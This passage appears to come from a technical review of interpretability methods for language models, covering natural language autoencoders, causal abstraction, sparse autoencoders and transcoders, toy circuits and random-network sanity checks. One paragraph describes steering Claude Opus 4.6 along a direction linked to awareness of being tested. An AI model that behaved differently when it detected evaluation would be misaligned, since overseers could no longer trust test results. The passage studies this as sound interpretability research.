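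Ayonrinde and colleagues' second requirement, independent additivity, does exclude input inversion. The explanation of several latents together must be the sum of their separate explanations. A weighted sum of fixed directions meets this requirement, but the model's own layers don't, because the effect of one word depends on the others. However, the requirement also excludes the product terms in PolySAE and the reconstructor in a natural language autoencoder. The reason for requiring additivity is that people can't keep track of interactions among thousands of latents, not that models work additively.

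Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply that their NLAs can't completely invert the input, because descriptions are under 500 tokens long and some training activations come from longer texts. Some descriptions quote sentences from the text, but most of their content isn't quotation. With so few tokens, describing the model's internal processing might reduce the error more than quoting would. The researchers accept that stronger training could still lead to inversion.

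The length limit prevents the verbalizer from copying a long text in full, but it could still summarise the text or copy its last few sentences. The reconstructor could rebuild much of the activation from either, since the most recent words matter most. In an informal experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a reconstructor that received the exact last 64 tokens reached an FVE of 0.81, whereas an ordinary NLA for that model reaches about 0.7. But the verbalizer was very bad at producing those tokens, and the pair reached only 0.19 before joint training. Afterwards the pair reached 0.67, though the verbalizer still got most of the wording wrong. This suggests that NLAs tend not to quote partly because recovering the words from one activation is difficult, not because the reward favours anything deeper, so a better verbalizer might quote more.

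A description can be redundant with the original text without quoting it. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines earlier methods in which a language model answers questions about another model's activations. When the researchers gave the answering model the original text instead of the activations, it did just as well on some tasks, so success on those tasks is no evidence that the method reveals anything about the other model. An NLA test needs the same comparison before a high score can count as evidence about the model's computation.

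### When any algorithm fits any network

Researchers often apply a stricter test than reconstruction, in which they change an internal state and check whether this has the effect their explanation predicts. Causal abstraction formalizes this test. A researcher proposes an algorithm for a task and looks for its variables inside the network. A reversible function called an alignment map rewrites a layer's activation as a new list of numbers and assigns some of them to each variable.

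Suppose a text mentions Juana and then Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the network should answer "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the last sentence starts with the first name or the second. The researcher runs the network on another text, whose last sentence starts with the first name, and copies the numbers assigned to that variable into the current run. The researcher then converts the result back into an activation and lets the network continue. If the network implements the algorithm, it should now answer "Kristi". The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

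Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task fits any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that leads to it.
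- The network's layers can be matched to the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The second condition means that an activation contains enough information to identify the input. The third means that some activation will produce any answer the algorithm requires. Roughly, the alignment map only has to link each input's activation to one that produces the required answer, so it is again a lookup table.

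In their experiments on a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, linear maps fit the proposed algorithms much less well at the third layer than at earlier ones, but with nonlinear maps this difference disappeared. The choice of map therefore affects whether the network appears to have finished using the algorithms' variables by the third layer. Nonlinear maps also matched the algorithm for choosing names to language models too small to do the task, and even to models with random weights.

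The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it. Sutter and colleagues found that learned maps generalized to new texts with familiar names, but a map tested on names absent from its training data had low accuracy. It is therefore important to test maps on new cases.

The theorem also doesn't apply directly to the decoders in autoencoders. It concerns alignment maps, which keep all the information in an activation and are trained to fit an algorithm that a researcher chose in advance. An autoencoder has to pass the information through a restricted code, and it is trained to reconstruct the activations without reference to any algorithm. The theorem therefore doesn't show that nonlinear decoders are unfaithful.

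Interventions that pass through a powerful decoder call for caution. Suppose a researcher edits a code, the decoder turns it into a new activation, and the model changes its answer as predicted. The decoder may have produced an activation that leads to the new answer even if the original activation didn't contain what the original code described.

The theorem does not apply if the map is restricted to linear functions, and some evidence supports this restriction. As one of the Pythia language models trained, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's ability to do the naming task, while the most flexible maps scored near 100% throughout. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also do some of the computation themselves. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model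 storing a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. However, most researchers have searched with linear maps and would easily have missed such a case.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

Even a linear decoder can describe an activation correctly and still misdescribe the model. A feature of the activations is a pattern that helps describe them compactly, whereas a feature of the model is a quantity that the model's computation uses. The two can differ because activations also contain patterns from the data that the computation may not use.

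Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, and outputs their sum. In the available data, y always equals x². The activations (x, y) then lie on a parabola, and a nonlinear decoder can rebuild them exactly from a single latent t, as (t, t²). A weighted sum with one latent can't do this, so the nonlinear decoder has less error with the same number of latents. But the network doesn't use the parabola. If it receives (2, 5), which isn't on the curve, it still returns 7.

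A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations exactly and still combine features that the model uses separately. Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers use colour and shape separately. The autoencoder can have one latent for each of the four objects, or it can have latents for blue, red, square and circle. Either set can reconstruct the activations exactly. The first set needs only one active latent per object and the second needs two, so training for sparsity favours the first, even though the second matches how later layers use colour and shape.

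Comparing description lengths doesn't correct this. If the four objects are equally common and each latent is coded independently, the first dictionary takes about 3.2 bits and the second takes 4. With other data, separate latents could be sparser, but that wouldn't prove that the model uses them, because the activations are the same whichever way later layers read them.

Some patterns in a model's activations are by-products of its arithmetic. An MLP might approximate x² with a weighted sum of ten neurons, and the next layer might use only that sum. The ten neurons' values also vary in other ways, which the weighted sum discards. An autoencoder trained on the neurons has to reconstruct all of this variation, and its loss does not indicate which direction the next layer uses. The latents could still look meaningful, since they would be active on texts where the model computes x².

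In this example, information from outside the activations solves the problem. The gradient of the output, which measures how the output responds to a small change in each neuron, points along the direction that the next layer uses. Transcoders also use more information than sparse autoencoders, because they learn from both an MLP's input and its output, but they don't always avoid the problem. If an MLP only rotated the parabola, a transcoder could divide the curve into short segments and predict the rotated version of each, so its latents would still reflect the shape of the data.

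Latents can be useful as a readable translation even if they divide things up differently from the model. A researcher who has latents for "red square" and "red circle" can add up their effects to find the effect of "red". This is a good reason to use such latents to find out what information is present, but it doesn't show that they describe the computation. By the same reasoning, the model's raw neurons and residual stream coordinates would describe it too. They have no reconstruction error, and a researcher could recover the effect of any linear feature from them, but only after finding the right combinations, which is the hard part.

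A model might also have no single dictionary for an autoencoder to find. Suppose it represents a thousand animals in a space of fifty dimensions, one for each attribute, such as size or furriness. Some parts of the model read the direction for "elephant" to retrieve facts about elephants. Others read the direction for "size", which also applies to houses. An activation equals a sum of animal directions and also a sum of attribute directions, so adding the two sums gives twice the activation. A dictionary that contains both sets therefore can't both rebuild the activation and give every latent the value the model reads.

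A researcher who used only an elephant's attributes would find the retrieval of elephant facts hard to follow, because it would appear as fifty small connections instead of one. This would be true even if, as one objection holds, an elephant defined entirely by its attributes isn't a separate concept.

These examples show that two dictionaries can have the same error even when only one matches the model, so choosing between them requires evidence about what the model does with the activation. The examples don't prove that sparse autoencoders usually fail on real models.

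### Changing the computation but not the text

A decoder can rightly describe the input where the model uses that information. A correct account of how a model answers a question about tennis will probably mention tennis. But on ordinary text, the input and the computation change together, so a description of one also predicts the other. Researchers can separate them by changing the computation without changing the text, then checking whether the description changes to match.

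Šekrst and Geld discuss a case that illustrates such a test. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A latent for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that latent and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt mentioned Dallas both times, so a code that only repeated the prompt would have stayed the same, while a description of the computation should have changed from Texas to California.

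When we edit an activation to test a decoder, the model's behaviour has to change as well as the decoder's description. Adding a large vector to an activation will change most decoders' descriptions, whether or not the model's later layers respond to it. If the description changes and the behaviour doesn't, the decoder may have detected something the model doesn't use.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a partial version of this test. On six sets of test prompts, they added or subtracted a direction associated with a model's awareness of being tested at every layer of Claude Opus 4.6's activations. On all six, the NLA's descriptions suggested this awareness more often when they added the direction and less often when they subtracted it. An NLA that only restated the prompts wouldn't have produced this result.

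However, they took the activations from responses that Opus wrote during the intervention, so the response text could differ too. The effect still appeared on tests where Opus never mentioned being tested, so it is less likely that the descriptions simply copied the response. Šekrst and Geld object that the state might represent something other than a belief about being tested, such as how artificial the prompt looks. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that the descriptions track an internal state than that they describe it correctly.

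The test also has to specify which part of the computation the description should cover. Suppose we replace the network that adds x and y with one that subtracts them. On the same data, the activations (x, y) don't change, so any decoder gives the same code even though the outputs differ. A description of one activation can show what earlier layers have computed, but it can't by itself show what later layers will do with it. Dingeto similarly uses "faithfulness" for the accuracy of individual claims, not for whether a description covers the model's downstream computation. To test an account of the later steps, researchers have to intervene on the activation and observe those steps, or use a tool that models them, such as a transcoder.

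## Tests on toy models whose workings are known

Researchers can check a decoder's description of a toy model against the correct one, because they set the network's weights or generate the activations themselves. They can't do this for a large language model, because nobody knows the correct description of its computation. One toy model is enough to prove that a decoder can fail in a particular way, and changing one setting at a time can show which part of the training loss causes the failure. But a toy model can't show how often the same failure happens in large models.

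### Two steps that become one

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests whether a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) recovers a circuit that the researchers built by hand. The network receives four inputs, a, b, c and d, each equal to 1 or −1, and computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d),

where XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The network has two MLP layers and no attention. Its first layer has four neurons:

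e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1).

Its second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and if they match, both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d, so i is 1 only when a differs from b and c differs from d. Each of the nine numbers has its own coordinate in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

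The researchers trained a CLT with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed both layers' outputs perfectly, yet none of its second-layer latents was ever active. It used only eight first-layer latents, of which two were active at a time on average. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote the results of both layers directly. The other four activated when one of the XORs was false, and cancelled the corresponding outputs.

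The CLT therefore describes the network as a one-step lookup table, but the network takes two steps. Its second-layer neuron computes the answer from e, f, g and h, so deleting that neuron removes the answer. Per-layer transcoders, which can't write to later layers, also reconstructed everything perfectly, but they kept both steps. Their second-layer latents read those four values just as the neuron does.

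The CLT's sparsity penalty favours the shortcut. When a and c are 1 and b and d are −1, the three active neurons are e, g and i. Suppose every latent has the value 1 and writes with length 1 to each coordinate it affects, and the constant in the tanh penalty is also 1. The table compares three ways to produce the same outputs.

| Latents used | Penalty |
|---|---|
| One each for e, g and i | 3·tanh(1) = 2.28 |
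| One for e and g together, one for i | tanh(√2) + tanh(1) = 1.65 |
| One for all three | tanh(√3) = 0.94 |

A per-layer transcoder can use either of the first two codes, but only a CLT can use the last. Once a latent for e and g is active, making it write i as well adds 0.05 to the penalty, whereas a separate latent for i adds 0.76. The difference is so large because the penalty depends on the length of one vector that joins all of a latent's decoder directions. If a latent writes to N layers with length 1 in each, that vector has length √N, while the separate lengths would sum to N. A TopK CLT has no such penalty, however many layers a latent writes to.

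The researchers suggest penalizing each layer's decoder direction separately, or letting a latent write only to the next few layers, but they tested neither. A reader who tried separate penalties on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how active latents were spread across layers.

### Signs of the shortcut in language models

The study also looked for this pattern in GPT-2 small, using 10,000 latents per layer. The CLT often had more than three times as many active latents at the first layer as at later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers at every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the influence on the model's top prediction came from the CLT's first two layers, whereas with per-layer transcoders it came about equally from every layer.

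The penalty argument predicts this, but a faithful CLT would also shift latents towards early layers, because it needs only one latent for a concept that persists across layers. The two Gemma tools also came from different training projects, so the CLT design may not explain the whole difference.

The researchers then compared the tools on a sentence from the MIT software licence, in which Gemma predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer graph combines latents for words related to selling with latents for lists of present-tense verbs. The CLT graph has no counterpart to the verb-list latents and makes the prediction look like pure memorization.

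The verb-list latents seem to correspond to something in Gemma. They were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Reversing their effect changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and the same intervention had a similar effect on an invented licence. This is good evidence that the CLT missed a general mechanism, but it doesn't prove that the original model depends on that mechanism for the memorized sentence. The researchers accept that the CLT may be right about that sentence.

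In an online discussion, one reader asked for inputs on which the CLT's answers differ from the network's, since only such differences would lead to wrong predictions. Such an input is easy to find for a hand-written lookup table. Four latents such as ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), one for each true case, give the correct i on all 16 inputs. But if a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 1, the network gives e = 2 and i = 1, while the table gives i = 0. The researchers had not run this test on their trained CLT. Georg Lange, a co-author, agreed that it would be interesting but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement than correct answers on new inputs. For example, two networks could multiply any pair of numbers correctly by different methods, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school.

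Another reader pointed out that a single layer can compute this Boolean function, and asked whether the missing step matters. Lange replied that the real circuit has two steps and that a CLT is meant to show how the model solved the task. The reader also suspected that the licence example was just one missed latent. Lange answered that the loss encourages such omissions, and said the team was working on more cases. The toy model supports the claim about the loss, but one licence sentence is weak evidence of how many circuits in Gemma are affected.

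### Memorizing a repeated input

Transcoders for a single layer can also replace a mechanism with a lookup table. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, uses a network that outputs the absolute value of each input number, with two neurons per number:

yⱼ = ReLU(xⱼ) + ReLU(−xⱼ).

The transcoder recovered these neurons almost exactly when trained on random sparse inputs. Olah then changed the training data so that 5% of it was copies of one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder learned an extra latent that is active on p and outputs p, although the network processes p like any other input. The latents for the first three numbers also shifted so that they were no longer active on p.

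Copying the network's neurons would require three active latents on p, but memorizing the answer would require only one. When Olah varied the strength of the sparsity penalty and the share of repeated data, the amount of memorization depended on the product of the two. This is more direct evidence of the cause than the Boolean study provides, because memorization disappears when either factor is removed.

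The memorizing latent gives the right output at p but responds incorrectly to small changes in the input. Suppose it computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes the result to the first three outputs. At p, it gives 1 for each. If x₁ rises to 1.1, the network raises only the first output to 1.1, but the latent raises all three. The Jacobian, which records how each output responds to each input, shows this mistake even though the reconstruction error at p is zero.

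Olah therefore added a penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the network's. To reduce computation, training compares how the two respond to small random changes in the input instead of computing the full Jacobians. The penalty almost eliminated the memorization, though some of the remaining latents were slightly rotated. Olah describes the results as preliminary and doesn't recommend an exact match in real models, because superposition adds many small effects to an MLP's Jacobian that a transcoder shouldn't have to copy.

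Shabalin and Piotrowski found mismatched Jacobians in real transcoders. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, six public transcoders matched the MLP's Jacobian less closely than a small set of the MLP's own neurons did, by 0.1–0.2 in cosine similarity. The mismatch alone doesn't show that the transcoders memorized anything, but Goodfire's CLT for GPT-2 has a more specific sign of memorization. On the prompts about the years of a war, one latent affected the prediction only when the starting year was 1711, whereas the known neurons work for many starting years.

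### Low error without the right directions

Toy data can show whether a sparse autoencoder, which doesn't model a computation, finds the directions that make up an activation. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with only a few directions present in each activation. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained 67–73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. A TopK autoencoder recovered nearly all of them in one of the two data settings, so the task was possible in at least that setting.

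*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a set of larger synthetic tests, scores recovery of the true directions separately from reconstruction. It pairs latents with true directions to make the overall match as close as possible, then averages the pairs' cosine similarities. It also checks whether several latents have learned the same direction.

Lower error can still go along with better recovery of the true directions. *Sparse Transformer* compared a transcoder with a sparse autoencoder on an MLP with known output vectors. The transcoder left 1% of the variance unexplained, and its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the known vectors. The sparse autoencoder left 3.8% unexplained and averaged 0.465. The ranking held across several designs and random seeds. Despite its low error, the transcoder's directions were far from exact.

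### Shapes built into the encoder

An autoencoder may miss a concept because its encoder can't separate that concept from others. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studies each latent's receptive field, the set of activations on which it is active. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active when a weighted sum of the activation's entries exceeds a threshold, so its receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A TopK latent is active only when its value is among the k largest, which gives it a more flexible, wedge-shaped receptive field that depends mainly on the activation's direction.

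Suppose three concepts produce activations near −3, 1 and 3 along a line. A ReLU latent is active everywhere on one side of a threshold, so if it is active at 1, it must also be active at −3 or 3. No choice of weights can therefore produce a latent that is active only for the middle concept.

Hindupur and colleagues tested a two-dimensional version in which some clusters of points lay closer to the origin than others. They used F1 to measure how well individual latents identified each cluster. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but no more than 0.5 on a cluster that no straight line could separate. TopK did only moderately well on both.

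A second experiment used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, each with points that varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 or 126 dimensions. TopK autoencoders used the same number of latents for every cluster and explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when that number exceeded the cluster's dimension. They needed eight latents to do so for the six-dimensional cluster. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders, which don't fix the number of latents, adapted better.

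The team designed an autoencoder called SpaDE to handle both problems. Each latent has a prototype, a point in activation space, and the encoder computes

z = Sparsemax(−λ·dist(x)),

where dist(x) lists the squared distances from x to every prototype. Sparsemax turns this list into nonnegative values that add up to 1, with zeros for prototypes that are much farther away than the nearest. With prototypes at −3, 1 and 3 and λ = 1, an activation at 1.2 activates only the middle latent. An activation at 1.9 gives the middle latent 0.7 and the latent at 3 the remaining 0.3.

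SpaDE scored 1 on both clusters in the two-dimensional test. In the other test, with suitable settings, the number of active latents nearly matched each cluster's dimension. In small transformers trained on an artificial grammar, SpaDE's best latents identified the parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU latents did less well. On activations from DINOv2, an image model, SpaDE scored highest for all ten image classes and perfectly for a few.

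These tests favour SpaDE because each data point belongs to only one of the labelled concepts. SpaDE's latents must sum to 1, which suits a choice between nearby prototypes. But an activation in a language model may represent several concepts at once, such as tennis, a question and French text. Hindupur and colleagues say that they focused on mutually exclusive concepts, and they don't claim that SpaDE is the best design in general. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) adds that an encoder's assumptions usually concern both which concepts occur together and how they produce activations, so researchers can't generally check the two separately.

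### Covering a circle with latents

SpaDE covers a continuous range of activations with prototypes. Ordinary autoencoders can do something similar, and *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) explains why this could stop them from learning rarer concepts. A feature manifold is a concept whose activations form a curve or surface. Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on points from a circle of radius 1. As they added latents, each became active on a shorter arc, and the total loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents.

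Four latents, pointing in both directions along each axis, can reconstruct the circle exactly. The extra latents help by reducing the penalty. To reconstruct (0.6, 0.8), the four-latent code needs values of 0.6 and 0.8, which sum to 1.4, while a single latent pointing in that direction needs only a value of 1. The table shows the average penalty with evenly spaced latents and λ = 0.1, assuming the encoder always finds the exact code with the smallest sum.

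| Latents | Average sum of values | Penalty | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.273 | 0.127 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.055 | 0.105 | 0 |
| 24 | 1.006 | 0.101 | 0 |

A real ReLU encoder can't produce all of these codes, so its losses will differ, but it has the same incentive to add latents.

Latents used for the circle are then unavailable for other concepts. Suppose the circle is present in half of all activations, and one more latent would reduce the average loss on those activations by 0.001. That lowers the overall loss by 0.0005. For a concept present in one activation in 10,000, a latent that reduces the loss on those activations from 1 to 0.1 lowers the overall loss by only 0.00009. Training therefore favors using the latent for the circle, although a person would learn more from a latent for the missing concept.

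Michaud and colleagues describe this trade-off with two power laws. The frequency of the i-th most common concept is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a concept with n latents is proportional to n^−β. If α is smaller than β, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to the total number of latents, N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With exponents α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an autoencoder with ten times as many latents finds only about five times as many concepts. In one simulation, where the most common concept was a manifold and all the others were single directions, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million concepts. The total loss follows a smooth power law whichever exponent is smaller, so a steady fall in loss with width doesn't show whether an autoencoder is still finding new concepts.

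The outcome depends on the manifold's shape. On the surfaces of spheres with six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured β at about 0.05, and adding latents kept reducing the loss up to at least 10,000 latents. But when the points also varied in distance from the origin, between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. This is probably because a ReLU latent isolates a short arc by subtracting a fixed offset, and the same offset gives a wider arc at a larger radius. The researchers consider varying distances more realistic, since concepts can be present more or less strongly, and this is their best argument that real autoencoders may avoid the problem.

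Their estimate of α for real models is less informative. They ranked the latents of public Gemma autoencoders by how often they were active, and found that frequency fell with rank i roughly as i^−0.57 to i^−0.74. They take this to suggest an α of about 0.5–0.7. But in the paper's formula the exponent is −(1+α), so α would be between −0.43 and −0.26, which favours learning rare concepts. Neither estimate is strong evidence, because several latents may share one concept.

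Many latents packed along one curve should also have nearly parallel directions. Michaud and colleagues found few latents with such close neighbours in the Gemma autoencoders. They examined the closest pairs in one autoencoder, those with a cosine similarity above 0.97, and found that one latent in each pair was never active. But Bhalla and colleagues found that autoencoders for Llama spread many latents over individual curves. Tiling therefore seems to happen in language models, but nobody has shown that it uses up enough latents to keep an autoencoder from learning many rare concepts.

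### From synthetic surfaces to Gemma

In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether effects measured on artificial surfaces also appear in a language model. They generated 150 surfaces in a 128-dimensional space, varying the surfaces' number of dimensions and curvature independently. They then trained TopK autoencoders with 256 to 4,096 latents, of which 32 were active for each input.

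Among surfaces with at least seven dimensions, the number of dimensions alone explained 82% of the variation in how quickly error fell as the autoencoders got wider, while curvature alone explained 9%. Curvature explained more of the variation in the widest autoencoder's error, 51% compared with 23% for the number of dimensions. The autoencoders reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly. A small set of fixed directions can match a flat surface but not a curved one, which bends away from those directions.

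Zaher and colleagues then analysed 844 public autoencoders covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models. In the 9-billion-parameter model, a measure of curvature explained 93% of the variation between layers in how quickly error fell as autoencoders got wider. In the toy experiment, they had linked that rate mainly to dimension. They attribute the difference to the error that remains at large widths, which makes error appear to fall more slowly. Most layers had autoencoders of only two widths, too few to separate the two effects.

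Engels and colleagues expected some error to remain however wide the autoencoder became. Six layers had autoencoders of enough different widths to estimate this error, and it was higher at the layers where curvature and dimension were higher. Curvature could therefore account for some of it, but six layers are too few to establish this. Curvature and dimension also rise together in Gemma, so only the synthetic surfaces provide evidence about their separate effects.

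## Tests on random networks and false descriptions

Researchers have no correct description of a large language model to check a decoder against, but they can create cases where a high score would be a mistake. One is a null model, such as a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Suppose latents from a trained network have an average auto-interpretability score of 0.85, and those from a random network average 0.84. Most of the 0.85 must then come from something the two networks share, such as the text they process.

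*Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes an older version of this test for explanations of image classifiers. If researchers randomize a classifier's weights, it computes a different function, so an explanation of why it recognized a bird should visibly change. Several well-known explanation methods failed the test.

The opposite test changes a network's weights without changing what it computes. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), in which Claude reads networks' weights and names their tasks, uses both kinds of test. The prompt always allows the answer "untrained / random weights", so if Claude confidently names a task for an untrained network, it is relying on its prior expectations. The researchers also reorder a trained network's hidden neurons without changing its outputs, so Claude's answer should stay the same.

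### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Heap and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each autoencoder had 64 latents for every dimension of the stream, with 32 active at a time, and learned from 100 million tokens of ordinary text. The researchers compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- a model with random weights that have the same mean and variance as the trained weights, matrix by matrix
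- the same kind of random model, but with the trained token embeddings
- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with random noise in place of the embeddings

In the noise version, a word gets a new random vector every time it appears, so the activations contain no information about the text. Explanations of its latents should therefore do no better than chance.

A language model explained 100 latents from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored the explanations mainly by fuzzing. On the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise version scored close to chance. The random versions scored relatively low on the smallest model, but the gap was smaller on larger models.

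Reconstruction quality was also broadly similar for the trained and random versions. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the experiment on the 70-million-parameter model. Their autoencoders explained 75% of the variance on average for the trained model and 71% for a random one. Loss recovered is not a useful measure for this comparison, because a random network predicts text badly with or without the reconstructions.

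Heap and colleagues found similar results with ten times as much training data and with autoencoders of other widths. On the 1-billion-parameter model, they also trained a much weaker autoencoder, with only two latents per dimension and four active at a time. It reconstructed activations clearly less well but got about the same auto-interpretability scores. The scores were therefore a poor guide both to the autoencoder's quality and to whether the network had learned anything.

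### What separates trained from random networks

The latents themselves differed. For each latent, Heap and colleagues took the excerpts that activated it most and calculated the entropy of its activity across tokens. The entropy is 0 bits if a latent is active on only one token, and 3 bits if its activity is spread evenly over eight.

In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models, entropy was usually lower, and the latents didn't become more complex in later layers. For example, a latent at layer 20 of a random model was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", which have nothing in common except that token.

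The noise version had high entropy at every layer, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of learning. The trained model differed in that some of its latents had both high entropy and good explanations. In the random models, explanations generally got worse as a latent responded to more tokens. An average explanation score hides this difference, because a latent for a single token is easy to explain.

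Lan and colleagues distinguished trained from random networks with another measure. They paired latents from two autoencoders by how closely their activity matched on the same text, then compared how the paired latents' directions were arranged. Autoencoders for the trained model showed very little similarity to those for the random model. But only about 1% of the pairs remained after filtering, and two autoencoders for the same trained model that differed only in their random starting weights had an average similarity of 0.376. Some of the difference between trained and random networks may therefore come from poorly trained autoencoders.

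An earlier result seems to conflict with the similar auto-interpretability scores for trained and random models. Heap and colleagues note that Bricken and colleagues found clearly higher scores for a trained one-layer model than for a random one. This fits the larger gap in the smallest Pythia model.

The other result comes from *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024), which studied a chess model whose only input is a list of moves, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3". For each of the 768 combinations of a piece and a square, such as a knight on f3, the researchers found the latent that best indicated whether that combination was on the board, and averaged these latents' F1 scores. They also tried to reconstruct whole boards from latents that were right at least 95% of the time when active. Autoencoders recovered much more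 about the board from trained models than from random ones.

Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because its meaningful concepts are sparse, whereas a useful chess concept may be present often. The measures also differ, since a latent scores well on the chess measures only if it tracks something the model must compute from many moves. A latent for the token "Nf3" would be easy to explain but a poor guide to the board ten moves later, when the knight may still be on f3.

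### Why random networks have readable latents

Heap and colleagues propose two explanations, which could both be true. One is that text already has a sparse structure and random networks preserve it. If an input is a sparse sum of directions, x = D·z, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives

W·x = (W·D)·z.

W changes the directions but not the code z. For example, the earlier activation (1.5, 0.866) has a code of 2 on tennis and 1 on question. If W doubles the first coordinate, the activation becomes (3, 0.866), the tennis direction becomes (2, 0), and the question direction becomes (−1, 0.866). The code is still 2 on tennis and 1 on question. An autoencoder could learn the new directions and identify both concepts correctly, even though W is arbitrary.

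The other explanation is that random networks create sparse structure of their own. The researchers generated inputs from 512 directions in 256 dimensions, with about five present at a time, and compared them with random noise. Autoencoders could describe the structured inputs with much sparser codes than they needed for the noise. After both had passed through a random MLP, the difference was much smaller, so the MLP's output seems to be fairly sparse whatever the input. Passing ordinary word vectors through a random MLP also made them easier to describe sparsely.

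However, sparse structure doesn't guarantee readable latents. The noise version scored near chance on fuzzing, which suggests that latents also need some consistent connection to the text, although that version used trained weights after the embeddings.

Heap and colleagues show that neither low error nor a high average auto-interpretability score is good evidence that an autoencoder has found something the network learned. They don't claim that latents from trained models are meaningless, and they accept that an autoencoder might faithfully describe the simple computation that a random network still performs.

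### Autoencoders with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained language model but makes part of the autoencoder random. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, its researchers trained ordinary autoencoders with 73,728 latents, along with three restricted versions:

- With a frozen decoder, every latent has a random direction that never changes, but the encoder learns as usual.
- With a frozen encoder, random weights determine what each latent responds to. Training adjusts only the latents' thresholds and the decoder.
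- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The table gives average results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 160 active latents. The editing score comes from RAVEL, which tests whether researchers can change one fact without changing others.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
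|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 72.1% | 84.9% | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 65.9% | 72.3% | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 69.2% | 79.7% | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 63.8% | 73.1% | 0.64 |

Auto-interpretability scores averaged 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

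Across two models and three layers, fully trained autoencoders were significantly better than the restricted versions at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. The paper's conclusion that the restricted versions match them is therefore too strong. Each comparison used only three random seeds, so the remaining probing and editing comparisons may have missed real differences.

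The restricted versions also learn more than their names suggest. The version with a frozen decoder still has a trained encoder, which can learn to activate a latent on texts about a single topic. In the soft-frozen version, a latent's direction can be 0.8·r + 0.6·v, where r is its random starting direction and v is any unit vector perpendicular to r. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular concept's direction, so training can set v close to that direction and give the latent a similarity of about 0.6 with it. Two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

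The researchers calculate that a soft-frozen latent has almost no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with an arbitrary concept's direction, but a similarity of 0.6 may be enough to do well on these tests. A stricter limit of 0.95 allows a similarity of only about 0.3. Under this limit, the variance explained fell to 69.1%, while one-latent probing fell only to 63.7% and editing only to 0.68. This is better evidence that accurate directions matter little for the two tests.

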